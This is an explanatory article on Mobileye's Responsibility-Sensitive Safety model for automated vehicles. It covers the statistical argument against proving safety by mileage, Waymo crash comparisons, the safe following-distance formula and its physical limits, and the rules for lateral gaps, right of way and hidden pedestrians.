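# Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: Mobileye's formal rules for automated driving

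## Why Mobileye proposed rules instead of counting miles

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model of careful driving for automated vehicles, which are driven by a computer in at least some conditions. It sets the distances a car should keep from other road users and how it must brake or steer when a distance becomes too short. Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes cameras and software for driver assistance, developed the model. The American chipmaker Intel bought Mobileye in 2017 and that October described it as the world's largest supplier of cameras for driver assistance.

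In August 2017, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed RSS as an industry standard that any carmaker could adopt, whatever the design of its cars. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive and an Intel senior vice president, developed the model with his colleague Shai Shalev-Shwartz. Shaked Shammah, also of Mobileye, was the third author. They revised the paper several times and changed some terms, replacing "blame time", the last safe moment before a situation turns dangerous, with "danger threshold".

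Shashua presented the idea in Seoul that October and asked industry and policymakers to agree on standards for assigning fault in a crash. In its announcement, Intel described a safe state in which the car could not cause a crash whatever other vehicles did. But the guarantee in the paper holds only while other road users stay within assumed limits, such as how hard the car ahead can brake.

Mobileye's researchers also had a commercial worry. They feared a "winter of autonomous driving", in which companies would promise and spend too much and the field would then stall, as AI research had in the 1980s. This might happen if nobody could show that the cars were safe, or if checking them cost too much.

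### The car that cannot escape

An automated vehicle has to work out what is around it (sensing), decide what to do next (planning), and carry out that decision with its brakes and steering. The third stage is well understood. Carmakers already had a standard for faults in electronics and software, ISO 26262, but a car with no faults can still make a terrible decision. In 2017 no standard covered the quality of those decisions, which is the gap RSS addresses.

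Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never causes a crash and can make up for reasonable mistakes by others. They don't require that it never crash, because some crashes are outside its control. They illustrate this with a car in the middle of a busy highway, with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides. If a neighbour swerves into it, the car has nowhere to go, and no earlier choice short of avoiding the highway would have helped. Forbidding this situation, they write, "amounts to staying in the parking lot", because it arises on any road with more than two lanes.

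### The case against proof by mileage

The usual alternative to rules is statistical testing, which means driving a great many miles and counting the crashes. Mobileye calls this "naive at best" for the level of safety it has in mind. It puts the risk of a death in human driving at 10⁻⁶ per hour and assumes that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, at 10⁻⁹. That target was inspired by aviation standards and the fatality rate of airbags, and Mobileye cites no survey of what the public would accept. The target amounts to one death per billion hours of driving, or thirty billion miles at an average of 30 miles per hour.

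The mathematics is short. Suppose a car crashes with probability p in any given hour, with p below 0.1, and that the hours are independent of each other. A tester watches it for m = 1/p hours. Since 1 − p ≥ e⁻²ᵖ for such small values, the chance of seeing no crash at all is

(1 − p)ᵐ ≥ e⁻²ᵖᵐ = e⁻² ≈ 0.135.

This is the paper's Lemma 1. So at least 13.5% of the time, the tester sees a clean record, and no analysis of that record can distinguish the car from one that cannot crash. For small p, the true chance of a clean record is higher, close to e⁻¹, or 37%. Reducing it to 5% takes about 3/p hours of testing, which raises the thirty billion miles to ninety billion.

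RAND, an American research institute, had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock estimated that showing reliability on deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which test fleets would need decades or centuries to drive. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites one of RAND's estimates, that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they match a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This figure comes from multiplying the 92 million miles that people drive per death by the same factor of three.

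The Mobileye paper's rough figure for human drivers is one death per million hours, or one per 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, so people drive two or three times more safely than the Mobileye paper assumes. Showing that an automated car is as safe as a human driver would therefore take even more miles than the paper's figure implies.

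Mobileye also argues that if an engineer changes one line of the planning code, nobody can know whether the change has introduced a new failure, so the thirty billion miles have to be driven again. This is a worst-case argument. Most changes surely leave most behaviour unchanged, but the mileage record cannot show which ones do. Mobileye also objects that a company can accumulate easy miles on empty roads. It raises the same objection to counting disengagements, the moments when a human safety driver has to take over, and it doubts that near-crashes predict the rare, difficult crashes.

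Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that driving the billions of miles in a simulator doesn't solve the problem, because validating the simulator is as hard as validating the car. Suppose a simulator predicts the crash rate of one version of the software almost perfectly, and engineers then install a new version that, with probability 10⁻⁸, does something odd that confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. The simulator may not model how people react to that behaviour, because the old version never did it, so its accuracy for the old software doesn't guarantee accuracy for the new. Simulation is still useful for finding faults, but by this argument it can't prove a crash rate of 10⁻⁹. They consider testing a car on a catalogue of scenarios little better, because engineers may tune the car to pass the catalogue and nobody knows how well a pass predicts its behaviour in other situations.

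### What driverless fleets have shown since

When the paper came out, no company had a large driverless fleet whose miles could be counted. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, now has one, and reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives in the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Companies report scrapes that ordinary drivers never mention, so a raw count would have made driverless cars look worse by comparison. Counting only the crashes judged reportable, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per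 mile than human drivers in the same areas and years.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares Waymo with human drivers using 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower overall. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies, including Cruise and Zoox, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

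Ordinary crashes are common enough that 64 of them suffice to compare Waymo with human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, so human drivers would have had about 203 crashes over the same distance. Chance might move a count of 64 up or down by about 16, which is too little to explain the difference. Even 7.1 million miles were enough for a first result. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that in 2024 Kusano and colleagues found 55% fewer police-reported crashes over that distance.

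Fifty million miles is too few to show whether a fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers. At 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 0.7 deaths over that distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have an even chance of recording none. Over its larger total mileage, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its human benchmark. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about three where human drivers would have had 58. This is strong evidence about severe crashes as a group, but the comparison doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries.

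These figures are limited because Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) cites analysts who caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. But Waymo adjusts the human benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which somewhat weakens the objection that its miles are easy. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 90% fewer bodily-injury claims even compared with recent models with modern driver assistance, so the advantage does not come only from Waymo's cars being newer.

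The paper was too dismissive of counting miles as a way to show that a driverless fleet crashes less than people do. Mile counts have shown this for Waymo over a small fraction of the distance the paper discussed. The paper's claim about 10⁻⁹ still holds, because Waymo added about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace thirty billion would take 150 years. The evidence also arrives only after the cars have carried passengers for years, and it combines every software version used in that period. Waymo calls the figures "retrospective validation" and uses other methods to judge whether its cars are ready. A regulator who must decide before launch, or a company about to replace its planning software, still needs some other kind of argument.

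The types of crash also support the example of the car with no escape. Careful driving does far more to prevent a car from hitting the vehicle ahead than from being hit from behind. In Teoh and colleagues' comparison, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

### Proving the planning, testing the sensing

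Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat planning and sensing separately. Planning cannot be tested on recordings, because what the car does changes what everyone around it does. They instead offer a proof that a car obeying the RSS rules will never be responsible for a crash, as the model defines responsibility. Sensing is easier to test. How the software interprets a recorded pedestrian doesn't change where she is, so engineers can run each new version over the same data. The car's own driving does slightly change what its sensors record, but they think they can correct for this by adjusting the data.

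The target for sensing is again 10⁻⁹ dangerous mistakes per hour. A mistake can be a miss, where the system classifies a dangerous situation as safe, or a ghost, where it detects a danger that isn't there and the car may brake hard at speed with someone close behind. An American driver spends fewer than 300 hours a year on the road, so at the target rate a driver would average one crash every 3.3 million years. By Lemma 1, testing for mistakes this rare would take more than a billion hours of recordings, which is a year's driving by 3.3 million cars.

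The authors' way out is to build three separate sensing subsystems on different technologies and let the majority decide. The combined system then misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it at once. Let p be the highest chance per hour that any one subsystem makes a given kind of mistake. If the subsystems fail independently, a particular pair fails together with probability at most p². The authors allow for some connection between failures by putting a factor c in front, so that the joint probability is at most cp². There are three possible pairs, which gives 3cp² for misses, and the same again for ghosts:

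probability of a dangerous mistake ≤ 6cp².

With c = 1, a total of 10⁻⁹ requires p of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one mistake in 77,000 hours. The paper's figure of roughly 10⁵ hours of data comes from this rate. Engineers test each subsystem separately against this modest target, and multiplying the subsystems' error rates gives the much lower total.

The result now depends on c, which Mobileye argues should be small because the sensors fail for different reasons. Bad weather affects cameras much more than radar, and stray metal objects cause errors in radar but not in cameras. Fog and heavy rain affect both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. But cameras tend to miss objects in these conditions, while lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there because of particles in the air, and the sum counts these two kinds of error separately. Mobileye adds that in thick fog the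 worse-affected sensors would report so much danger that the car would slow down, and a false alarm at low speed does little harm.

This argument from physics is plausible, but no measurement supports it, and the result is very sensitive to it. If subsystems each miss a danger once in 100,000 hours, and any two share one miss in a hundred because of some odd object that neither recognises, then c is 1,000 and the bound on misses rises to 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, three hundred times the whole target. The test data would almost certainly not reveal the problem, because any given pair would fail together only about once in ten million hours and the recordings cover 10⁵ hours. Lemma 1 applies to shared failures as well as to crashes, so checking c by counting would require the billion hours that the design was meant to save.

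### The rules in plain words

For planning, Mobileye started from the duty of care in tort law, the part of law that deals with harm to others. The duty requires reasonable care from anyone whose actions could hurt someone, and courts decide what is reasonable. RSS is one interpretation of that duty in mathematical form. Mobileye wanted it to agree with human judgement and to be checkable by proof. The company also wanted cars to be able to get through traffic. A car that changed lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust would be careful but would block the road.

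The revised paper builds the model on five common-sense rules, and Mobileye lists the same five on its website:

1. Do not hit the car in front. Keep enough distance to stop if it brakes suddenly.
2. Do not cut in recklessly. Keep a safe gap to the side as well, and respond when another driver drifts into it.
3. Right of way is given, not taken. A car with priority must still give way to a driver who ignores it, if that prevents a crash.
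4. Be careful where visibility is limited. Near a school, expect a child to step out from behind a parked car.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

The fifth rule covers danger that appears too suddenly for the other four to handle. If an object drops into the car's path, the car should swerve into the next lane, even across a line it may not normally cross, if the swerve does not cause another collision.

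## The safe following distance and its physical limits

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn Mobileye's first rule, not to hit the car in front, into a formula by starting with a straight, single-lane road and assuming the worst case they consider reasonable. The front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car speeds up during its response time, then brakes less sharply than the front car until both have stopped. The safe distance is the shortest starting gap that prevents a collision in this case.

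### Building the formula

The rear car travels at speed vr and the front car at speed vf. The response time ρ (rho) is the longest delay before the rear car starts to brake, and a is the greatest acceleration it may use during that delay. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least bmin, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most bmax.

During the response time the rear car travels vr·ρ at its original speed and another ½·a·ρ² because it is accelerating. By then its speed is vr + a·ρ. A car that brakes steadily at a rate b from a speed v stops after v²/(2b), so the rear car needs a further (vr + a·ρ)²/(2·bmin). The front car also moves forward before it stops, by vf²/(2·bmax), which gives the rear car extra room. The safe distance is therefore

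d = max(0, vr·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (vr + a·ρ)²/(2·bmin) − vf²/(2·bmax)).

If the front car is much faster, the sum can come out below zero, and the maximum then sets it to zero.

The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, but they could also collide before then. The proof rules this out by assuming that bmin is smaller than bmax. If the two cars ever reach the same speed, the front car then slows more quickly, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end, so checking those two moments is enough. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, goes through this argument case by case for readers from logic and software science, and calls the braking assumption crucial.

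### What each assumption costs

Hasuo gives example values of ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s², bmin = 4 m/s² and bmax = 8 m/s². Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, or 90 km/h. The rear car covers 7.6 m during the response time and reaches 25.6 m/s. It then needs 81.9 m to stop, while the front car needs 39.1 m. The safe gap is 7.6 + 81.9 − 39.1 = 50.4 m.

A car at that speed covers 50 m in two seconds, so the result agrees with the familiar two-second rule. The two differ at lower and higher speeds because braking distance grows with the square of speed. With the same values, the safe gap is 1.2 seconds at 45 km/h and 2.6 seconds at 126 km/h.

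Changing one value at a time, with both cars still at 25 m/s, gives these gaps:

| Change | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 50.4 m |
| Rear car does not accelerate (a = 0) | 46.6 m |
| Rear car guarantees 8 m/s² (bmin = 8) | 9.5 m |
| Response takes one second (ρ = 1) | 78.1 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² (bmax = 10) | 58.3 m |
| Front car can stop instantly (bmax unlimited) | 89.5 m |

The assumed difference in braking accounts for more than three quarters of the gap in the example. Even if the rear car responded instantly, it would need a gap of 39 m, because it is assumed to brake only half as hard as the car ahead. That distance would be zero if both cars braked equally hard.

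But an engineer can't simply choose the higher bmin, because the car must also brake that hard whenever the gap is too short. A car that follows at 9.5 m therefore has to make something like an emergency stop each time it gets slightly too close. For this reason, Hasuo describes bmin as the hardest comfortable braking, which is well below what good brakes can do.

Near the values in the example, each extra tenth of a second of response time (ρ) adds almost 4 m to the safe distance, because the rear car keeps moving and may also be speeding up. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving software that runs outside the vehicle. Any network delay would then count towards ρ.

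The value of bmax is a guess about how hard the car ahead can brake. A higher value protects against more vehicles but lengthens every gap, and an unlimited value means driving as if every car ahead were standing still. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) defends assuming that the car ahead will brake like a human driver and not like a race car, because extra caution would worsen traffic flow and annoy other drivers. Mobileye wants regulators to set the value.

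If the front car brakes harder than bmax, the proof no longer applies, but the cars won't necessarily crash. For example, if the rear car keeps the 50.4 m gap and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car can still stop in time by braking at 4.4 m/s² instead of 4, which is easy on a dry road. Setting bmin below the rear car's full braking capacity therefore leaves a reserve in case the assumptions about other cars are wrong.

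### When the gap becomes too short

On a single-lane road, a situation is dangerous when the gap between the two cars is shorter than the safe distance. From the blame time on, RSS limits what both cars may do, and these limits are called the proper response.

During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate faster than a. After that, it must brake at bmin or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it is standing still and the gap is unsafe, it must not start moving. The front car's only obligation is not to brake harder than bmax. The rear car must respond this way even if the front car has not braked, because waiting for the brake lights would use up the time the formula allows for.

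These definitions assume that nobody drives backwards. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention a car that slows on a hill, rolls back and hits the car behind it. Common sense blames the front car in that case. They define the safe distance differently for cars moving towards each other. Both cars must brake, and the one on the wrong side of the road must brake harder. The safe distance is the sum of the two stopping distances rather than their difference. With the example's values, and both cars braking at 4 m/s² for simplicity, two cars approaching each other, each travelling at 25 m/s, need 179 m.

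### A crash midway through braking

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), a closer examination of the formula that Intel paid for, confirmed it for common situations but found crashes that it misses. Koopman and Osyk worked for Edge Case Research and Weast worked for Intel, so this was a joint project and not an independent review.

The missed crashes happen when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the car ahead is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at only 3 m/s². If both start braking at the same instant (ρ = 0), the rear car needs 56 m to stop and the front car needs 67 m. Subtracting the front car's stopping distance from the rear car's gives a negative number, so the formula sets the safe distance to 0 m.

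But the rear car starts out 10 m/s faster. After two seconds both cars have slowed to 14 m/s, and the rear car has travelled 44 m while the front car has travelled 34 m. If the initial gap were less than 10 m, the rear car would have hit the front car, even though its calculated stopping point is well behind the front car's.

Koopman and colleagues repair this by finding the moment when the two speeds are equal. Let w be the difference in speed at the end of the response time, so that w = vr − vf + (a + bmax)·ρ. If the rear car is still faster at that point and has the stronger brakes, the gap shrinks by another

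w²/(2·(bmin − bmax))

before the speeds match. They add this to the distance lost during the response time and require the larger of the total and the original formula's result. In the example, w is 10 m/s, and 100/(2 × 5) gives the missing 10 m.

The original proof assumes that bmin is smaller than bmax, so it does not cover this case. A car that assumes strong brakes on every vehicle ahead avoids the problem, but with bmax set to 8 in the same example, the formula gives 31 m, three times the necessary distance. The error appears when engineers try to shorten the gap behind a vehicle with poor brakes, such as a heavily loaded truck. They might well want to do this, because long gaps are the main practical complaint about RSS.

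### Ice, hills and other people's brakes

The formula takes braking rates as given, but they depend on the road. Friction limits the braking force to the friction coefficient μ times the force pressing the car onto the road. On a level road, this limits deceleration to μ·g, where g is 9.8 m/s². On a downhill slope of angle θ, the car presses less hard on the road and gravity pulls it forward, so the limit falls to g·(μ·cos θ − sin θ). If μ is 0.1 on ice, braking can't slow a car descending a 10% slope.

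Turning also uses some of the friction available for braking. A car that takes a bend with a radius of 125 m at 25 m/s needs 5 m/s² of sideways acceleration. If its tyres can supply 8 m/s² in total, about 6.2 m/s² remains for braking. Banked roads, suspension and loose gravel complicate the calculation.

Koopman and colleagues also point out that nobody knows exactly how well the cars can brake. Most cars are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, but owners fit better brakes and stickier tyres, and the friction coefficient μ can exceed 1 for some materials. The rear car may have hot, worn or wet brakes. On the same stretch of road, the front car may brake on a cleared tyre track while the car behind it, slightly to one side, has its wheels on ice. The front car could also hit a boulder and stop faster than any brakes could stop it, or swerve aside and reveal a much slower vehicle close ahead.

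Koopman and colleagues' most extreme example is a steep valley with ice near the bottom. The leading car slides through the valley and partly up the far side, unable to stop. The car behind has left a large gap, but it reaches the ice and slides down too. The leading car then slides backwards, and the two collide at the bottom. Koopman and colleagues admit that this may sound far-fetched, but cars and even trucks do sometimes slide backwards down icy hills.

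Allowing for such conditions everywhere would make the car useless. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps for different combinations of braking, with both cars at 25 m/s, a response time of half a second and an acceleration of 0.3 g. When the rear car is on ice and the front car has good grip, the gap is more than half a kilometre. By the formula, that corresponds to guaranteed braking by the rear car of about 0.7 m/s² or less. Other drivers would not tolerate such gaps on a dry summer day. Assuming a single worst case for all weather leaves the car very little permissiveness, the engineering term for freedom to drive without breaking safety rules.

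### A separate proof for each set of conditions

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the car's operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to drive. Each part, which they call a micro-ODD, has its own limits on braking and friction. One might cover dry, fairly flat divided highways at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and another icy hills. Engineers prove that a following distance is safe in the worst case within each micro-ODD, and can test that case on a track. The car switches between micro-ODDs as conditions change.

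A separate part is worth having only if it allows a noticeably shorter gap in a common situation and the car can tell when it applies. To tell, the car might need to test its brakes from time to time. Rare conditions can share one cautious set of limits, and a car forced outside all the parts would usually stop. A company could start with cars driving below 20 km/h in many conditions and add faster driving as engineers prove each new part.

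The car may still choose the wrong part. The proof for dry roads is sound, but the car may be wrong about the road being dry. Koopman and colleagues want it to weigh the evidence with Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior estimate of a risk and revises it as clues arrive. For example, the car should prepare for ice when temperatures freeze after rain, even before its sensors detect any, and should expect a child when a ball rolls into the street. They left the full mathematics of switching between parts to later work.

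They acknowledge that the proposal might look like "just shuffling uncertainty around", but it lets engineers check the physics within each part and concentrate on how well the car recognises its surroundings. That recognition still has an error rate, and showing that dangerous mistakes are extremely rare takes the enormous amounts of data that Mobileye hoped to avoid. The car also has to predict changes in the road surface, because if it is following at 50 m on a dry road and notices ice only on reaching it, it can't open up a 500 m gap in time.

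### What the rule does to traffic

The effect of RSS on traffic depends mostly on the parameter values chosen. If every car is 5 m long and travels at 25 m/s with exactly the minimum gap, a lane carries about 1,600 cars per hour with the example's values. It carries about 1,100 if the response time is one second, and 6,200 if the rear car guarantees braking at 8 m/s². Real traffic is never so regular, but with such a wide range it is hard to say that RSS itself speeds traffic up or slows it down. In 2019 Mattas and colleagues compared RSS with human drivers in a freeway simulation and, as Koopman and colleagues note, varied the parameters.

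Safe spacing doesn't necessarily reduce road capacity. Le Vine (2017) studied automated cars that obey a related legal principle, the assured clear distance ahead, which requires drivers to be able to stop within the clear stretch of road. Their maximum flow was higher, but their speed fell more steeply as congestion grew.

Several researchers who tested RSS found it too cautious. Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) describe its following distance as long enough to harm traffic efficiency and propose a change for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance behind the one ahead. Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety in freeway car-following*, used 6,146 car-following episodes, including 223 near-crashes, from a study of everyday driving in Shanghai. In the RSS distance formula, they replaced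 the rear car's greatest possible acceleration with its acceleration a moment earlier, whenever that was positive, and added a small gap for when the cars are stopped. They then built the original and modified versions into two car-following controllers.

The modified rule allowed higher average speeds and shorter gaps. RSS made at least 80% of the human drivers' near-crashes less severe. In most of these near-crashes, one controller with the modified rule raised the average minimum time to collision from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds, and the other raised it from 1.53 to 3.44 seconds. Time to collision is how long two cars have before they hit if neither changes speed.

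This is good evidence that RSS can help in situations that human drivers handle badly, and that some of its caution is unnecessary. It is weaker evidence for the new formula alone, because the change made acceleration less stable and the researchers had to adjust the controllers too. The possible reduction in following distance is also modest when the car responds quickly. In the example at 25 m/s, removing the rear car's acceleration altogether shortens the 50 m distance by only 4 m. With a response time of one second, it shortens the 78 m distance by 14 m.

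Larger reductions in following distance have to come from the braking values, which researchers have tried to learn from real traffic. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and evaluation of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model of autonomous car-following maneuvers*, fitted the model to recorded human driving. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety based on Naturalistic Driving Data* (2021) also fitted it to recorded driving, using a method that needs few records of crashes or near-crashes, and evaluated the result on driving in Los Angeles. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how nearby vehicles will move, estimates their acceleration and braking limits from their past paths, partly to reduce excessive caution.

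Recorded driving shows how hard people usually brake, which is less than how hard they can brake. A driver who has been braking gently may still brake hard when a child runs into the road. If engineers set bmax from ordinary driving, they make the gap too short for the emergency braking it is meant to allow for. The risk is smaller in a prediction system such as *SafeCast* than in software that sets a car's minimum distance.

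Mobileye responded to the concern about traffic with a proposal for human-driven cars. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) argues that a car can brake early and gently when its driver gets too close to the car ahead, without slowing everyone else. The paper contrasts this with cutting a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h, which makes journeys driven at the limit take about two thirds longer. It also criticises automatic emergency braking, which waits until a collision is one or two seconds away. If a car at 10 m/s follows another at 9.99 m/s, a system with a two-second limit does nothing until the gap is 2 cm.

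Their system instead limits jerk, the rate at which braking builds up. Gentle braking gives the driver behind more time to react and makes a false alarm less dangerous, so engineers can make the system more sensitive and let it work at high speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues project that it would prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, which fits their assumption that sensing or braking fails in about one dangerous situation in a hundred. An IIHS study of cars on the road found that existing warning and emergency braking systems prevent 64% of front-to-rear crashes with injuries.

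The paper doesn't simulate traffic flow, but its equations show that braking more gradually, which would mean fewer sudden stops for drivers, requires a larger gap between cars. With both cars at 25 m/s, the example's braking limits and no response delay, a rear car that reaches 4 m/s² immediately needs a gap of 39 m. If its braking builds up at 2 m/s³, it takes two seconds to reach 4 m/s² and the car needs 63 m.

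Braking gently helps protect a car from being hit from behind, a risk that the following-distance rule otherwise leaves to the rear driver to manage. Qi (2024) argues in *Dilemma of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Longitudinal Mixed Autonomous Vehicles Flow* that RSS alone cannot guarantee safety among human drivers, and proposes a driving strategy that tolerates their errors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did not require the front car to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, because it might have to brake for another car ahead at the same moment.

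## Side gaps, right of way, hidden pedestrians and the proof

Cars on a multi-lane road often drive side by side, so a short lengthwise gap can't count as dangerous by itself. RSS therefore also defines a safe sideways distance. Two cars collide only if they are too close in both directions at once, so RSS defines a situation as dangerous only when both gaps are unsafe.

The safe sideways distance is based on the same reasoning as the safe following distance. In the worst case, both cars veer towards each other during the response time with the greatest sideways acceleration the model allows. They then brake sideways at a guaranteed rate, which in practice means steering straight again. The gap is safe if a small margin, μ, remains once neither car is moving sideways.

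Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give no values for sideways motion, so the ones used here are illustrative: a response time of 0.3 s, sideways acceleration of up to 0.5 m/s², sideways braking of 1 m/s² and a margin of 10 cm. One car drives straight while its neighbour drifts towards it at 0.5 m/s. The drifting car covers 17 cm during the response time and 21 cm while braking, and the other car could move 3 cm towards it. With the margin, the safe gap is 52 cm. It grows to 1.12 m if the neighbour drifts at 1 m/s and shrinks to 17 cm if neither car is drifting.

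No car holds a perfectly straight line, so the model ignores small wobbles. If a car returns to its earlier sideways position before straying by half of μ, its sideways speed counts as zero. On bends, the model measures a car's forward position along the lane's centre line and its sideways position in lane widths from that line. A car that follows the edge of a widening lane therefore has no sideways speed in the model.

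### Cutting in

A driver's duty depends on which gap became unsafe last. When two cars are side by side, the lengthwise gap is already unsafe, so danger begins when one drifts too close to the other. Both must then stop moving towards each other, but a car holding its lane is already doing so, and only the drifting car has to correct. When one car follows another in the same lane, the sideways gap is already unsafe, so danger begins when the rear car gets too close, and that car must brake.

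In the earlier example, two cars at 25 m/s need about 50 m between them. If a driver moves into the lane 30 m ahead of another car, the lengthwise gap is already too short when the sideways gap also becomes too short. She must then stop moving across, and if she continues and they collide, she is responsible. If she moves in 60 m ahead, the situation is still safe, and if the gap later becomes too short, the driver behind must brake. A 5 m car merging between two others at the same speed needs about 50 m at each end, or a total gap of about 106 m, which is rare in busy traffic.

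Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* requires the driver behind to make a "minimal evasive effort", such as moderate braking, even when the cut-in was reckless. This duty applies if the other driver fails to respond and a legal way out exists. The car plans its escape by assuming that the other vehicle will keep its present acceleration. The escape must end the danger without breaking the car's duties to anyone else, so a driver need not swerve into a car alongside. A driver who could have escaped legally but didn't try shares the responsibility.

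Overtaking on a two-way road works similarly. With the values from the earlier example, two oncoming cars at 25 m/s need 179 m between them. A driver who pulls out when the oncoming car is 100 m away is responsible if they crash, because her sideways move created the danger. If she pulls out at 250 m and both cars keep going until they crash, both drivers are responsible, since both had room to brake.

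### Right of way

These definitions break down where roads cross. Measured from the main road, a car approaching on a side road has a very high sideways speed, so its sideways gap would nearly always be unsafe. Drivers on the main road would have to slow down for every car waiting to join. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues solve this by giving one route priority and defining the lengthwise distance at a junction differently. "Ahead" now means closer to the area where the routes overlap. Who must brake depends on what made the distance safe just before the danger arose:

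| Just before the danger | Who must brake |
|---|---|
| The car without priority could stop before entering the other route | The car without priority |
| One car was ahead, and the other could stop behind it | The car behind, even if it has priority |
| Neither applied, but the cars could not reach the same point at the same time | Both, lengthwise and sideways |

The second row formalizes "right of way is given, not taken". A green light gives a route priority, but doesn't entitle a driver to hit a car stuck in the junction. At 14 m/s (50 km/h), a car with the earlier example's values needs 31 m to stop. If the stuck car is 40 m away, the driver with the green light must prepare to stop behind it. If another driver runs the red light 20 m in front of her, he is responsible, though she must still try to avoid him.

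Mobileye admits that this can put all the blame on the driver with priority. Suppose a car runs a stop sign, and the driver on the main road has room to stop but doesn't brake. Most people would blame both, but under RSS only the driver on the main road is responsible. Mobileye defends this as caution because RSS will never clear an automated car that people would blame, but that is true only when the automated car has priority. If the automated car runs the stop sign, RSS clears it even though, by Mobileye's own account, people would partly blame it for the crash. The RSS definition of responsibility therefore doesn't forbid the manoeuvre, though traffic law still does.

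In car parks, which have neither lanes nor routes, the model limits how quickly a car can change its speed and the curve it is driving along, and checks whether the areas that two cars could reach overlap. In an emergency, each car is expected to brake while staying close to its current curve, so that others can predict where it will go.

### The child behind the parked car

The same rules apply to pedestrians, with different values. Pedestrians have priority in a residential street, but on a fast road with a pavement, drivers may assume that people on the pavement will stay there. A standing pedestrian could set off in any direction and, with a response time of 0.5 s and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², would cover 50 cm before stopping, so a car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius. For someone running at 10 km/h, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a distance of about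 15 m, but their stopping formula gives only 5.2 m with the same response time, acceleration and braking.

The hard case is a pedestrian the car can't see. Mobileye calculates how slowly the car would have to drive if it had to be ready for a child running out from behind every parked car. A front camera would first see the child when she was 0.3 m ahead, and the car needs more than 0.4 m to stop from 1 m/s. So it would have to pass at less than 1 m/s, even with 5 m between it and the parked cars.

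Mobileye's rule is more lenient. A car travelling at a reasonable speed is not responsible for hitting a hidden pedestrian if it meets two conditions. First, it must not accelerate once she becomes visible, and after the response time it must brake until it stops or hits her. Second, its average speed from the moment she becomes visible until the collision must be lower than hers.

Both averages cover the same length of time, so the car simply has to travel a shorter distance than the pedestrian. If she must cover x metres to reach the car's path, a car that can stop within x metres is certain to meet this condition. A car at speed v that brakes at a guaranteed rate b needs vρ + v²/(2b) to stop. Setting this equal to x gives a speed limit:

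v = b(−ρ + √(ρ² + 2x/b)).

With b = 4 m/s² and ρ = 0.3 s, the limit is about 3 m/s (11 km/h) when the car passes 2 m from the parked cars, and 5.2 m/s (19 km/h) at 5 m. Braking at 8 m/s² raises these limits to 3.7 and 6.9 m/s.

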